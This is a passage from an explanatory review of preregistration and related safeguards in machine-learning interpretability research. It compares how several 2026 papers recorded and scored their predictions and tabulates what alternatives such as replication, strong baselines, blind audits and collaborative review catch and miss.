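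The field does have individual papers that report how their predictions turned out. Two of the interpretability studies covered earlier, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Bugaud, reported their failed predictions. Six other papers from 2026, mostly from neighbouring parts of machine learning, show how much these records vary.

All six teams kept their own records without using an outside registry, so how well outsiders can check the dates depends on what each team released. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies the rules that language models keep or lose during training, has the best record. It includes the frozen registration document, with later changes added as dated amendments, so readers can compare it with the results. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026), on a method for training AI agents, gives the commit in which each prediction first appeared, but the full history will be made public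 only after peer review. *LawKAN* (2026), which builds known mathematical laws into networks, offers its dated journal only to editors and reviewers on request, so other readers have to trust the researchers.

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, explains that "pre-registered" means recorded in a hashed file in the project's own repository. Every paper that uses the word should be this clear. The study also identifies a set of predictions that its researchers calculated only after the group experiments.

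Predictions differ in how specific they are. The same study predicted a transition at 0.435, give or take 0.03, which leaves little to argue about. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which examines why combining two trained models sometimes fails, attaches a confidence to each of its 14 original predictions, so readers can score them. By contrast, one prediction in *Coverage, Not Credit* gives an exact number without a margin of error, so it is unclear how close a result has to be. *LawKAN* counts a prediction as met if the result reached the threshold or fell into a "boundary branch" described in advance. This is legitimate, but a prediction with two ways to succeed is easier to meet.

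Failures appear in large numbers. The table includes *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a study of how to evaluate language models.

| Paper | Predictions scored | Came true | Failed | Partial, unclear or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LawKAN* | 130 | 83 | 29 | 18 |
| *Coverage, Not Credit* | 28 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
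| *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Across the four papers, 111 of 182 predictions came true, or 61%. This figure isn't comparable to the 96% in ordinary psychology papers, because some of these predictions concern small technical details and a team can raise its total by adding easy ones. *Coverage, Not Credit* calls its own count "bookkeeping, not a success rate". These teams also chose to publish a full list, so their honesty is weak evidence about teams that didn't.

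*Natural Ungrokking* has two features worth copying. It gives a separate verdict to predictions that couldn't be scored because a measurement or intervention failed its own check, so a broken test counts as neither a success nor a failure. It also reserves three training runs, which have never been evaluated, for predictions about a future replication.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* takes a position close to Rubin's. It bases its credibility on reporting all ten hypotheses and does not claim outside registration. Reporting that six of them failed makes the paper more believable, but without an outside record, nobody outside the project can confirm that there were only ten.

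A fair test of preregistration in interpretability would assign it at random. Organisers could build networks with known mechanisms and ask many teams to explain them, with half the teams registering predictions before they open a sealed test set. They would then count correct explanations, a much better measure than the number of positive results. If 40% of explanations were correct without registration and 60% with it, the test would need about 100 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than would volunteer. AI agents could run several hundred such projects, though their bias towards a good story may differ from people's.

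### What other safeguards catch

Many of the mistakes described earlier would have survived a dated prediction. The main alternatives catch different faults:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | An explanation or threshold chosen after the result | A false explanation that predicts the same result |
| New data or newly trained models | A finding that holds only where researchers first saw it | A quirk that the old and new data share |
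| Strong baselines and random controls | A result that a simpler method or an untrained network can match | A flexible choice of which result to report |
| Networks with known mechanisms | A method that misses real mechanisms or finds false ones | Problems that appear only in large, naturally trained models |
| Blind audit | A tool that works only when its user already knows the answer | Faults unlike the ones that the organisers planted |
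| Replication | Luck, coding errors and unreported choices | An assumption that both teams share |
| Continuous review | Faults and contradictions that come to light after publication | Anything that nobody bothers to examine |

Strong baselines and random controls have the best record so far in interpretability. They overturned the early results for SAE probes and showed that some interpretability scores depend little on what a network has learned. Researchers can add them even years after publication.

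Networks with known mechanisms let researchers check an explanation against the correct answer, which they don't have for real models. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to do the same for SAEs. Because they knew every feature in the data, they could see that SAEs that seemed to explain the data well had missed most of the features.

In a blind audit, one team trains a model with a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. This protects against storytelling quite well, because the investigators must commit to an answer before learning the truth, and everyone can then see if a plausible story was wrong. Blind audits work best for questions such as whether a model has a hidden goal. They are much harder to arrange for a claim about GPT-2, because nobody knows the right answer.

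Replication tests a claim directly, whatever the original researchers did. Claesen and colleagues recall that when researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, the average effect was half as large as in the originals. Interpretability experiments are usually much cheaper to repeat than psychology experiments, but researchers still get little credit for replications. Lan and colleagues mention one organisation, Second Look Research, that aims to replicate interpretability and AI safety studies and publish the code.

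Lan and colleagues propose continuous collaborative review, which addresses what happens to such checks afterwards. Useful criticism of a paper is often buried in a chat server or a Twitter thread, where later readers won't find it. On their platform, people could add criticism at any time. Auditors would follow shared guidelines and trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone showed that a circuit depended on one kind of ablation, for example, readers could quickly find every later paper that had built on that circuit.

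Biology offers a precedent in MIAME, a shared standard for the minimum information that researchers must report when they measure the activity of many genes at once. In their survey of interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a common framework for evaluating the field's claims, but say its scope and standards are still evolving.

Lan and colleagues admit that their platform would be of little use without participants, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Participation is a serious worry because the preregistration workshops at NeurIPS also depended on goodwill, and most of the last group of proposals never led to a results paper there. A platform requires less work at a time, but it also offers less reward than a publication. Nobody has yet tested whether the platform would improve the research.

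The eight example guidelines in the proposal's main tables include testing on held-out data, reporting negative cases and running the method on random models. None requires a prediction in advance. Such a guideline would be easy to add, since a researcher could post the prediction on the platform before the experiment, and the result, criticisms and any replications could later appear beneath it. Readers could then see whether the explanation came before the result and whether it held up when other people tested it.
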